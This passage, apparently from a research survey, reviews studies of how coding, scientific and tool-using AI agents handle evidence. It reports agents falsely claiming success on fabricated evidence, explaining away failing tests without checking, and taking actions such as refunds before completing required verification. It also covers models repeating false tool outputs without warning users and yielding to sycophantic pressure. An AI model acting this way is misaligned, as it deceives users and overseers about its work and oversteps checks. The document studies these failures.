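They also tried running o1 at low effort more than once and keeping the attempt with the lowest overthinking score. Two attempts raised the resolution rate from 21.0% to 27.3%, and three raised it to 30.3%, slightly above a single attempt at high effort. Two attempts cost $800 and three cost $1,200, compared with $1,400 for high effort, though these figures seem to leave out the cost of the judge. The method could work even if overthinking doesn't cause failure, because the judge's score can reflect signs of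 failure, such as an agent quitting right after an error message.

### What goes wrong in failed attempts

A more direct way to study disregarded evidence is to read failed trajectories and find the decisive error in each. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,184 failures on 89 command-line tasks, covering seven models and three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every trajectory and decided the final labels.

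| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|
| Acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7 |
| Lacking the necessary knowledge | 24.0 |
| Neglecting a stated requirement | 14.9 |
| Choosing a reasonable plan but carrying it out badly | 8.8 |
| An obstacle in the environment | 8.8 |
| Misreading output or an error message | 4.4 |
| Continuing despite contradicting evidence | 4.1 |
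| Acting before basic checks | 3.7 |
| Other | 0.6 |

Continuing despite contradicting evidence was therefore a rare cause of failure, and unchecked assumptions were the most common. These assumptions usually came early. The decisive error typically occurred at step 7, and the median attempt was 27 steps long.

The categories can overlap. In one task, a Gemini agent had to set up a shared directory. It ran a command to create the directory and then add a user group using a program called sudo. The command returned "sudo: not found", which meant that sudo wasn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the directory, and eventually created it in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues count this as an unchecked assumption, but the agent also misread the evidence. The second part of the command would run only if the first succeeded, so the error implied that the directory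 already existed.

Error signals appeared in 74% of successful attempts and 72% of failed ones. Agents responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful attempts, but in only 37% of failed ones. This gap is weaker evidence that failed agents ignored signals than it seems, because the researchers identified the point of no return in hindsight, as the point after which the agent never got back on track. In failed attempts, the median point of no return was around step 12, while the median first visible signal came around step 16. Many of the failed agents probably had no signal to respond to in time.

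After the point of no return, agents in 24% of failed attempts mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, and in 15% they mainly repeated the same approach. The judge in the overthinking study would have scored the repetition favourably as long as the agent waited for each result. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) similarly found that failing agents repeated cycles of actions without adapting. They also found that an agent's action contradicted its stated reasoning in only 0.5% to 4.8% of steps, but these mismatches were strongly associated with failure.

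Misreporting was more common than one might expect from the causes in the table. In 26% of the failed attempts that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success on the basis of fabricated evidence. In 84% of those cases the fabrication began at or after the point of no return, so it was usually a response to failure rather than its cause. The study included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models may misreport less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed a task.

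### Failing tests that agents explain away

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) measured how often current agents dismiss a failing test. Ten agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, added features to existing software in two to ten stages. The agents could write and run their own tests. Hidden tests determined whether each stage succeeded, but the agents never saw the results and kept building on their own code.

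Out of 2,630 stages, 367 ended with the agent's last test failing. In 321 of those (87%), the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. The agent could have checked this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but did so in only 23 of the 321 cases.

The dismissals were more reasonable than they sound. Of the stages that ended on a failing test, 45.2% passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 52.7% of those that ended on a passing test. A failing last test was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely in a stage that failed the hidden tests as in one that passed them, so by Bayes' rule it should hardly change an agent's confidence in its work. The link may be weak because agents fix the failures they recognise as their own, so the ones that remain more often have another cause. The agents' clearer mistake was not checking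 their explanations when one more test could have supported or refuted them. The hidden tests covered only new behaviour, not damage to older features, so we don't know how many of the dismissals were correct.

Passing tests were weak evidence too, partly because the agents had written many of them. An agent that misunderstands a request can build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test, and the test will then pass. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed but the hidden tests failed. In 34, the agent's instructions had explicitly stated the first expectation that its code violated. An agent can therefore run many tests that have little chance of contradicting it.

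Agents also rarely went back to check their earlier work. In 94.9% of stages that followed a failed one, they never noticed the earlier error. They noticed it in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. A stage passed the hidden tests of new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a successful stage, but only 22.6% of the time after a failed one. Loss of earlier text from the context doesn't seem to be the main reason, since results differed by only 5 to 6 points depending on whether the scaffold had shortened the agent's history.

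However, checking isn't always necessary. *Beyond Resolution Rates* reports that the agent Trae, with a Doubao model, resolved 78% of its tasks while hardly testing its changes. An agent that usually writes correct code the first time loses little by skipping tests, but its user has no evidence of which attempts worked.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Skipping a check matters more when the next action is hard to reverse. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested agents on 656 cases in six fields, including infrastructure, finance and healthcare. In one example, a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. Before issuing it, the agent must find the right charge, confirm that it is a duplicate and check that it is eligible for a refund. An automatic evaluator tracks which facts the agent has established about each charge. If the agent issues the refund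 before completing these steps, it fails the case even if the refund was correct.

The researchers tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two scaffolds. In tasks that called for a single action, agents that acted did so before finishing the required investigation 37.0% to 66.9% of the time. When they finished investigating first, they succeeded 93% to 100% of the time in nine of the ten model and scaffold combinations. In tasks where the right decision was not to act, agents also stopped before finishing the investigation in 21.7% to 62.9% of runs.

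Agents were much better at judging evidence than at collecting it and acting on it. When Lin and colleagues supplied all the evidence and a proposed action for 100 of the single-action tasks, three combinations judged the action correctly 95% to 99% of the time. The same agents succeeded in 28% to 52% of the tasks when they had to find the evidence and act themselves. All the proposed actions in this comparison were valid, which favours an agent that approves everything. A follow-up included valid, invalid and undecidable actions, and supplied the proposed action even when agents had to find the evidence. Seven combinations scored 5 to 22 points lower when they had to find the evidence themselves, and one scored higher. Working out the action may therefore account for much of the original gap.

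To test how much agents respond to evidence, the researchers removed one decisive record from each of 43 tasks. Three combinations then acted 37 to 45 points less often, but still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent called the tool that should have supplied the record, although it may not have seen that the record was missing before it acted. In 22 of the tasks, the researchers also altered a record so that it violated a condition for acting. This reduced actions by 55 to 70 points, so the agents usually responded to contradicting evidence. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 still acted in about a quarter of cases when given the altered records in a second scaffold.

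Warning agents that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect. When the record was missing, agents acted in 20 or 21 of 43 cases with the warning and in 20 to 23 without it. They acted in only 6 to 10 cases when the requester said that somebody had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. This is surprising because the statement, if true, supports acting. The agents may have become suspicious when they couldn't find a record that the requester had vouched for.

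Neither Lin and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues varied reasoning effort within a model, so their results can't show whether agents would check more if they reasoned less. But the scaffold clearly affected agents' behavior. GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of single-action tasks in one scaffold and 29% in the other. In the second scaffold, however, it also took no action in 37% of tasks, compared with 1% in the first, and its overall failure rate was almost the same in both.

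## Scientific agents and experiments that refute their hypotheses

A scientific agent runs experiments to find out whether its explanation is true, whereas a coding agent runs tests to find out whether its program works. A scientific agent that disregards its results can therefore end up defending a false theory.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight domains. In four domains, the agent mainly had to carry out a known procedure: simulating molecules, modelling surfaces, training a machine-learning model or operating an atomic force microscope. In three, it had to form and test hypotheses to identify a molecule from its spectra, find which ions were in a solution, or work out a hidden network of resistors. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell in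 between.

The experiments used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, each in two scaffolds. One was ReAct, in which the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as one stream of text, and the other used structured tool calls. The hypothesis-driven tasks were hard for all three models. With ReAct, Claude scored 60% on the easiest ion problems and 28% on the hardest, while GPT-4o scored 6% and 0%.

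### From a trace to a graph

To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate a sample of the trajectories in two passes. In the first pass, it labelled the steps. A hypothesis is a revisable claim, a test is any action that seeks information, evidence is what a tool returns, and a judgment is the agent's interpretation of that evidence. A commitment is a refusal to revise an answer that the evidence doesn't fully support. In the second pass, Claude linked the steps into a graph. For example, a link can show that evidence informs a judgment or contradicts a hypothesis. An update is a link from one hypothesis to a revised version of it.

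In one annotated run, Claude tried to identify a molecule. It proposed an isopropyl ester (hypothesis) and simulated its NMR spectrum (test), which shows how many hydrogen atoms produce each signal. The simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogens where the measured spectrum had one from three (evidence). Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester" (judgment), which the annotation links to the hypothesis as a contradiction.

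Claude should have revised its hypothesis at the next link, but it didn't. It wrote that simulations "are approximations and can have errors" and submitted the isopropyl ester (commitment). This was a poor excuse, because a simulation can slightly misplace a signal, but the proposed structure itself determines the number of hydrogens.

### How often agents left evidence unused

The researchers then searched the graphs for patterns such as evidence with no link to any later step. The following results come from just over 600 of the 25,000 runs. Agents left some evidence unused in 68% of these runs and left at least one hypothesis untested in 53%. They never revised a hypothesis in 71%, and revised one in response to contradicting evidence in 26%. Only 7% contained several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

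| Pattern (% of trajectories) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence unused | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| A hypothesis never tested | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| No hypothesis revised | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| A hypothesis revised after contradicting evidence | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23 | 24 | 8 |

The paper's appendix also gives rates of revision after contradicting evidence (4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o), but the table's figures fit the overall rate of 26% much better.

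The 26% is a share of all trajectories, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent, for example because its first hypothesis was right. Science News instead describes it as how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence to change their output. Only about 29% of trajectories contained any revision, so most trajectories with a revision had at least one prompted by evidence. For Claude, more trajectories contained a revision after contradicting evidence (41%) than an unresolved contradiction (23%).

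Some of the unused evidence was clearly important. In one run, Claude retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the correct one, then guessed other structures one at a time without consulting the list. But the 68% probably also includes trivial cases. The annotation rules counted every tool output as evidence, apparently even a confirmation that a file had been saved, and a trajectory was included in the 68% if it left even one output unused.

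This may be why the rate was highest in the procedural tasks (82%), compared with 66% in synthesis planning and 60% in the hypothesis-driven tasks. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents don't adapt their reasoning to the task. But by their own measure, agents left evidence unused less often in the hypothesis-driven tasks, where evidence matters most, than in the other two groups.

The annotation could also make evidence appear unused when the agent used it much later, because Claude added links within windows of 20 messages and had instructions to omit any link it was unsure of. Three experts reviewed 25 of the annotated trajectories and agreed with Claude's annotations 95.7% of the time, but agreement on the links Claude added is weak evidence about the ones it missed.

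One of the paper's examples seems to contain such an error. GPT-4o mistook a folder called SW for a file, and the annotation marks this belief as never revised. But a later simulation used the file Si.sw inside that folder, so the agent had evidently corrected the mistake without saying so.

Claude also annotated its own trajectories, but there is no obvious sign that it favoured itself, since its rate of unused evidence was the highest of the three models.

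The study does not show that long reasoning makes agents neglect evidence, because it never compared the same model with reasoning on and off. One of the three models it tested, gpt-oss-120b, is a reasoning model, although Science News reports that agents built on reasoning models have yet to be tested on these tasks. It left evidence unused much less often than the other two, but it also revised its hypotheses least often. Neither result is a fair test of reasoning, because the model made fewer tool calls than Claude, which gave it less evidence to ignore, and 41% of its trajectories contained malformed responses.

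### What the variance analysis measures

The researchers also estimated how much the model and the scaffold each contributed to success. They first gave the models separate questions about the knowledge and reasoning that each domain required. From the answers, they estimated each model's abilities using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability and question difficulty together. They then fitted a formula of roughly this form to the results of the agent runs:

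**log-odds of success = baseline + knowledge + reasoning + scaffold + tool documentation + task**

The model's abilities accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and difficulty level for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5%, and "verbosity" for 0.1%.

Verbosity here means how detailed the tool descriptions in the prompt were, from a one-sentence summary to a full guide with examples, so the last figure is not evidence about the effect of reasoning length. The study did find that agents wrote more per message in domains where they scored lower, but hard problems could have caused both.

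The scaffold figure is also easy to overinterpret because the formula has a single scaffold term for all three models, so opposite effects partly cancel out. Switching from ReAct to structured tool calls raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 0% to 100% on surface modelling, from 0% to 80% on machine learning, and from 5% to 78% on the easiest synthesis problems. On the middle level of ion problems, the same switch lowered Claude's score from 46% to 22%.

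Both scaffolds were also very simple and differed mainly in how the model expressed its actions. The study therefore can't show that a scaffold designed to manage hypotheses would make little difference. Because the graphs cover only ReAct runs, they can't show that agents neglect evidence equally in both scaffolds.

### Replaying part of an earlier run

In another experiment, the researchers tested whether a good start would help. They used tasks that agents solved 20% to 80% of the time and began each new run with steps from an earlier run, either the first one or two or all but the last one or two. The program repeated the earlier tool calls so that the environment matched the history, and the agent continued as if the steps were its own.

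In the machine-learning tasks, giving agents one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise their success rate. In the tasks on spectra, ions and synthesis planning, early steps didn't help, and agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful run, with most of the work already done.

Nearly complete failed runs did the most harm in the spectra and ion tasks, where success fell to 12% or less, while it stayed at 40% or above in the machine-learning tasks. The drop fits the experiments with stale traces, in which models often repeated a wrong conclusion already in their context. But a failed run in the ion tasks had also used up some of a limited sample, so the agent may not have had enough left to recover.

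Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the faulty reasoning persists even when agents receive nearly complete successful runs. However, the results they report for this experiment are success rates, which rose when agents received those runs.

### Familiar answers against new data

Later studies tested scientific agents on other tasks, and some changed the evidence directly instead of relying on annotations. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, used 18 questions about single-cell datasets, which record gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they removed the evidence for the answer from one version of the data and changed the evidence in another version to support a different answer. They checked every edit with a statistic chosen in advance.

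An agent earned credit for "evidence-grounded accuracy" only if it answered correctly with the original data, changed its answer or flagged the problem when the evidence was missing, and switched its answer when the evidence was reversed. Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without any data, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%.

In one run, the agent had to say which gene identifies endothelial cells, but the researchers had deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the dataset. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". Ruling out the alternatives is a sensible way to answer a multiple-choice question, so the 41% partly reflects a strict definition.

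The clearest result is that hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93% on ten tasks. The agents could therefore usually read the data correctly, but their prior knowledge of the named genes seems to have competed with it. Some of this resistance is justified, since a biologist would also suspect an error in a dataset that contradicted a well-established fact.

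*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) tested a Claude agent on simulated worlds whose physical laws differ slightly from the real ones. In one world, drag grew with speed to the power of 1.6. In one run, the agent estimated the exponent at about 1.54 but reported the familiar linear law because it was simpler. That law still predicted new data well enough to pass the test. In another world, gravity weakened with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2, and the agent found the unfamiliar exponent in four of five runs. In one of those runs, it rejected Newton's law because the orbits slowly rotated.

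The agent may give up a familiar law more readily when the data clearly rule it out. It didn't always find the right replacement, though, and failed to recover the altered spring law in any of five runs. The study is unfinished and has few results from worlds that follow the ordinary laws.

An agent that rejects a false claim can still defend its own conclusion badly. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) gave five coding agents a partly misleading hint about how to identify particles in a simulation. All five rejected the false part after examining the evidence, but one justified its choice of measurement with a physical explanation that its own data contradicted.

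*Into the Unknown* (2026) had agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers and found that longer runs didn't necessarily produce better work. The agents failed partly because they checked their results too leniently and backtracked too little.

### Recording beliefs in a registry

One possible remedy is to make the agent record its beliefs outside its reasoning trace. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a scaffold, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP), that keeps every hypothesis in a permanent registry. The agent gives each hypothesis a starting probability and a testable prediction. To change the probability, it has to attach a piece of evidence and explain the change. If the evidence is a computation or an analysis, it must also certify that the method was sound. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is 0.8 or higher,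 and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or lower.

The agent, based on GPT-5.5, studied which crystal structures a machine-learned model of atomic forces favors, and why. In one run, it assigned a probability of 0.50 to a textbook explanation based on electronic structure, then lowered the probability to 0.14 after testing the explanation. It then proposed a refined version, whose probability fell from 0.58 to 0.18. The registry records which evidence prompted each change.

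Takahara and Mizoguchi compared HEP with an agent that planned its work but had no registry, using three runs of each. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs, while the HEP agent regularly moved from evidence to an update. This difference arose partly because only the HEP agent had a tool for recording updates. The comparison doesn't show whether HEP led to more accurate conclusions.

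HEP controls when a belief can change, but the agent still chooses the new probability and judges its own evidence. Across three research questions, every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that these may have been good hypotheses, or the agent may not have tested them severely enough. Hypotheses that the agent made by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support.

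The protocol also depends on the model's ability to use it. GPT-5.5 either reached a verdict on each hypothesis or gave a reason for shelving it, whereas GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses open. In one run, GPT-4.1 did computations but never attached the results to any of its three hypotheses.

### Making rival hypotheses predict the result

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, go further by turning each hypothesis into a causal model that makes numerical predictions. The model consists of a graph showing which variables affect which others, along with equations for those effects. The agent keeps several rival models and repeats these steps:

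1. It chooses an experiment on which the models disagree strongly.
2. It records each model's prediction before running the experiment.
3. It compares the predictions with the result and writes a rule describing what each model got wrong.
4. It changes the relevant part of the model, such as a link or an equation.
5. It checks the revised model against all earlier results and discards it if it no longer fits them.

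In one simulated gene network, four initial observations favoured a model in which gene B activates gene C. The agent then tested conditions where this model's predictions differed from those of a rival model in which B suppresses C. In two of them, the first model predicted values of 6.69 and 24.56, and the rival predicted 0.60 and 78.25. The observed values were 1.61 and 115.25. Neither model was accurate yet, but the rival was closer both times. After 16 observations, the agent correctly changed the link from activation to suppression.

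Zhao and colleagues also tested EvoSCM against an ordinary agent using the same model, in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws. The explanation score measures how well an agent described the underlying law.

| Model | Explanation score, ordinary → EvoSCM (%) | Successful runs, ordinary → EvoSCM (%) | Experiments used, ordinary → EvoSCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8 → 65.3 | 1.9 → 38.1 | 1,045 → 736 |
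| GPT-5.5 | 51.6 → 75.1 | 7.3 → 56.4 | 2,206 → 1,685 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.6 → 79.1 | 34.8 → 43.8 | 5,296 → 3,543 |

If scaffolds accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in success everywhere, we would expect far smaller gains than these. EvoSCM helped the strongest model least, possibly because that model already managed its hypotheses better.

An agent seems to benefit from experiments that could prove it wrong as well as from a clear record of what it believes. With GPT-5.5, replacing the causal models with free-text hypotheses lowered the explanation score from 75.1% to 48.2%, slightly below the ordinary agent's. Choosing experiments at random lowered it about as much, to 47.5%. The score fell to 63.5% when the agent explained each result after seeing it instead of predicting it first, and keeping only one hypothesis at a time had nearly the same effect.

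All the experiments took place in simulations, where the agent can intervene easily and the researchers know the right answer. In the gene network, the agent also started with a set of possible models that included both rivals. It had to choose between known explanations, which is easier than thinking of a new one after an experiment refutes the old one.

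## Accepting tool outputs that are wrong

An agent that always accepted its test results would avoid many of the failures of coding and scientific agents, but it would also accept wrong output from a broken tool. A search engine may return an outdated page, or a program may print the wrong number. *Tools Fail* (2024) calls most such failures "silent" because they produce no error message. If the model's own answer was right, it should keep that answer and reject the tool's output.

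### Two kinds of error

When a tool's output contradicts a model's answer and one of the two is right, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Model changes its answer | Model keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | Correct update | Error: resists good evidence |
| Tool is wrong | Error: accepts false evidence | Correct resistance |

In a study that uses only false tool outputs, a model that changes its answer less often always scores better, even if it would make just as many errors once correct outputs were included. In a hypothetical example, a model's answer conflicts with a tool's output in 200 cases, and the tool is right in 100 of them. The model changes its answer in 90 of the cases where the tool is right and 60 of the cases where it is wrong, so it rejects 10 correct outputs and accepts 60 false ones, for a total of 70 errors. Its developer then adds a warning about unreliable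 tools, and the model now changes its answer in only 40 of the cases where the tool is right and 10 of the cases where it is wrong. It accepts false outputs 10% of the time instead of 60%, but it also rejects 60 correct outputs, so it still makes 70 errors.

The warning greatly reduces accuracy if the tool is usually right. With 900 accurate outputs and 100 false ones, the same rates would give 850 correct answers before the warning and 450 after it.

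Signal-detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to decisions about when to act, separates the two things that could have changed. Let *H* be the share of accurate outputs that make the model change its answer, and *FA* the share of false outputs that do. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(H) + z(FA)\big)$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28). The sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the model tells accurate outputs from false ones. The criterion, *c*, measures how reluctant it is to change its answer. In the invented example, *d*′ is 1.03 both before and after the warning, while *c* rises from −0.77 to 0.77. The model has become more reluctant but no better at judging the tool.

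### One false output in a successful run

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (2026) tests how agents respond to a single false tool output. The researchers took runs in which an agent had correctly answered a HotpotQA question, altered one important tool output, and let the agent continue from there with accurate tools. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of alteration.

The agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the judged runs. In about 63% of those successful runs (54.8% of all judged runs), they did so without saying that the earlier evidence was wrong. GPT-4.1 reached the right answer 94% to 98% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B did so 71% to 78% of the time. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually didn't notice false evidence that was fluently written.

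A silent recovery gives the user the right answer but no warning that a tool is unreliable. It also doesn't show whether the agent rejected the false output or just found the answer elsewhere. The design partly explains the high recovery rate, since every original run had succeeded and all later tool calls were accurate.

### When feedback is worse than none

Agents do much worse when the bad outputs continue. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept an agent's prompt and tools the same and varied only whether the tools returned accurate results, wrong results or no evidence. With no evidence, the agent had to rely on its own knowledge. The HotpotQA scores below measure word overlap with the right answer, and the others are percentages of correct answers. FEVER is a fact-checking test, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

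| Model and task | Accurate results | No results | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FEVER | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FEVER | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, the agent did worse with wrong results than with no results. But when only the first search returned wrong results, Qwen scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, not far below its score with accurate results. This fits the high recovery rate after a single false output.

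The search test is weaker evidence of gullibility than the calculator test, because its wrong paragraphs were off-topic but not necessarily false. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps with these paragraphs, so many of its runs probably ended while it was still searching. In those runs, it failed to give up on a useless tool. The calculator test covers only 100 problems, but it did give the agent false results. The calculator changed whole-number results by about 10% and gave the same wrong value whenever the agent repeated a calculation.

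### False outputs against correct answers

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the outputs of three tools for 14 models: web search, a program that runs code, and a second language model that summarises documents. When a search question asked for the German chancellor, the false answer could be plausible (Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor), a made-up name ("Teslan Fengrave") or unrelated ("11"). Models repeated plausible false answers 68.0% of the time, made-up ones 36.9% and unrelated ones 12.6%. Even on questions they usually got right without searching, they repeated the plausible false answer 56.4% of the time.

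Trusting the search was still sensible overall. Six of these models answered about 53% of the questions correctly from memory and 94.2% with accurate search results.

Accepting absurd numbers is harder to excuse, because a rough estimate would often have exposed the error. When the code tool's output was wrong by a factor of between 2 and about 100, models repeated it 24.5% of the time. They seem to have given more weight to where the numbers came from than to whether they were plausible. Six models accepted smaller errors 40.2% of the time when the outputs came from the tool and 1.8% when the same outputs came from the user, although the models' access to tools also differed between these conditions.

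In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave Qwen2.5 agents a tool that predicts a scientific paper's subject from the network of citations around it. The 7-billion-parameter agent gave the tool's answer at least 97.6% of the time. Agreement averaged 60% for the 1.5-billion-parameter agent and 97% for the 3-billion-parameter one, so more capable models deferred more. Wang and Vemuri call this deference blind, but the tool was more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter agent working alone (71% against 42% on the easiest group of papers). A better criticism is that this agent made only one tool call in 83% of cases, when it could also have requested a score that flags predictions likely to be wrong.

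A false report can even override what a model sees. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) showed a model pictures of objects along with a written report from an object detector. When the report correctly said the detector had found the object, the model gave a probability of 0.993 that the object was visible. When the report falsely said the detector had found nothing, the probability was 0.142. An instruction to distrust tools that contradict the picture raised it only to 0.461.

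Bayes' rule could produce similar numbers. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.83 from the picture alone, and treated the detector as 97% accurate, would end up at about 0.99 after a correct report and 0.13 after a false one. But real tools may be less reliable than that. Liu and colleagues had another model check 802 real tool outputs against the images, and it judged at least 309 to be wrong. These labels are rough, since two rounds of labelling disagreed on 35% of the cases. In those 309 cases the agent had the right answer before the call, and it switched to a wrong one 13.9% of the time. Real errors may do less harm than the false report because many of them don't bear directly on the question.

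### Instructions to be sceptical

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an instruction to compare search results with prior knowledge lowered acceptance of false answers from 75.4% to 67.6%, but it also lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 90.9% when the results were correct. Even if every false answer avoided became a correct one, this instruction would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of search results were false. An instruction to verify conflicting results with further tool calls worked better, lowering acceptance to 70.0% for search, and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code, with no loss of accuracy when the tools were right.

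Reliability labels had little effect on whether models accepted false search results. Models accepted them 71.5% of the time when the label rated their reliability at 0.10, and 73.7% of the time when it was 0.95. By Bayes' rule, the difference between those two ratings should often have determined whether a model believed the result.

Filtering out bad results can also lower an agent's score. Zhang and colleagues fetched each search result twice and discarded it unless the two copies largely agreed. In their tests with Qwen2.5-7B, no false result passed this filter. But when 30% of results were false, the filter discarded about half of all results, as expected if both copies had to be accurate (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 kept). Depending on the share of false results, filtering raised Qwen's HotpotQA score by 0.5 to 5.9 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 1.7 to 4.8. An agent without search results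 has to answer from memory, and Llama scored only 2.9 that way.

### Both errors in the same model

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both errors in four small models. When a model's first answer was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" When the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note with evidence for the right answer. The table gives averages over four datasets.

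| Model | Drops a right answer under pressure (%) | Corrects a wrong answer given evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 |

The models that gave in to pressure more often also corrected themselves more often. But Qwen3-8B gave in 56 percentage points less often than Llama-3.2-3B and corrected itself only 10 points less often, so it was both less likely to change its answer and better at telling evidence from pressure.

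Stronger models also differ in how well they resist misleading context. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, asked models the same 1,000 questions with no hint, a misleading hint and a correct hint. Misleading hints lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 96.0% to 86.1%, and that of Seed 1.8, a ByteDance model, from 93.3% to 56.7%. Correct hints raised accuracy to 98.5% for GPT-5.5 and 98.1% for Seed. Although Seed was much easier to mislead, it benefited only slightly more from correct hints, which reduced its errors by 72%, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5.

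A model can look safe because it rejects most claims, valid or not. In *CausalT5k* (2026), a test of causal reasoning, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of invalid claims but accepted only 40% of valid ones. GPT-5.2 rejected all the invalid claims and accepted 90% of the valid ones.

Other models often make both errors. In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to list which rules still fitted a growing set of examples. Qwen3.5-9B failed to keep the right list after redundant evidence in 47% of test cases, and failed to revise it properly after a correction in 60%. This was a strict standard, since a test case counted as a failure if the model failed in any of several repeated runs. Giving the model instructions on how to track the evidence raised these rates to 49% and 69%.

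Some models ignore correct results from the same kind of code tool that others trust too much, so a model's trust does not depend on the tool alone. In one mathematics problem from *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a model had to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to a curve. Its reasoning gave 18 and its code gave the correct answer, 17, but it answered 18. Ignoring a correct result accounted for at least 15% of errors in every combination of model and problem set that the researchers examined.

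Their remedy has the scaffold prompt the model to trust the result if the model's confidence in the code it wrote is high, and otherwise to reconsider its reasoning and code. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points. Unlike a general warning, this method responds to a sign that a particular output may be wrong.

### Thinking mode and false outputs

Yang and colleagues tested thinking and non-thinking versions of two Qwen3 models. The last column covers only questions that the model usually answered correctly without the tool.

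| Model and tool | Accepts false output, non-thinking → thinking (%) | Gives up a correct answer, non-thinking → thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, search | 81.9 → 63.1 | 75.2 → 38.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, summaries | 42.2 → 32.5 | 21.5 → 24.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, code | 52.2 → 39.4 | 52.2 → 37.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, search | 75.7 → 57.7 | 66.4 → 44.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, summaries | 38.6 → 35.5 | 21.4 → 22.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, code | 37.9 → 19.2 | 34.0 → 17.0 |

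The thinking versions accepted fewer false outputs from all three tools. On the code tasks, they were also about 22 points more accurate without the tool, so their own answers deserved more trust. But the acceptance figures cover only false outputs, so they can't show whether thinking improved the models' judgement of tools or just made them more reluctant to change their answers.

The traces show that models often noticed a problem with a tool's output and repeated it anyway. When the thinking versions repeated a false number from the code tool, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false search or code results included a warning to the user. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that Qwen2.5-7B failed more often when its first step contained more expressions of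 doubt.

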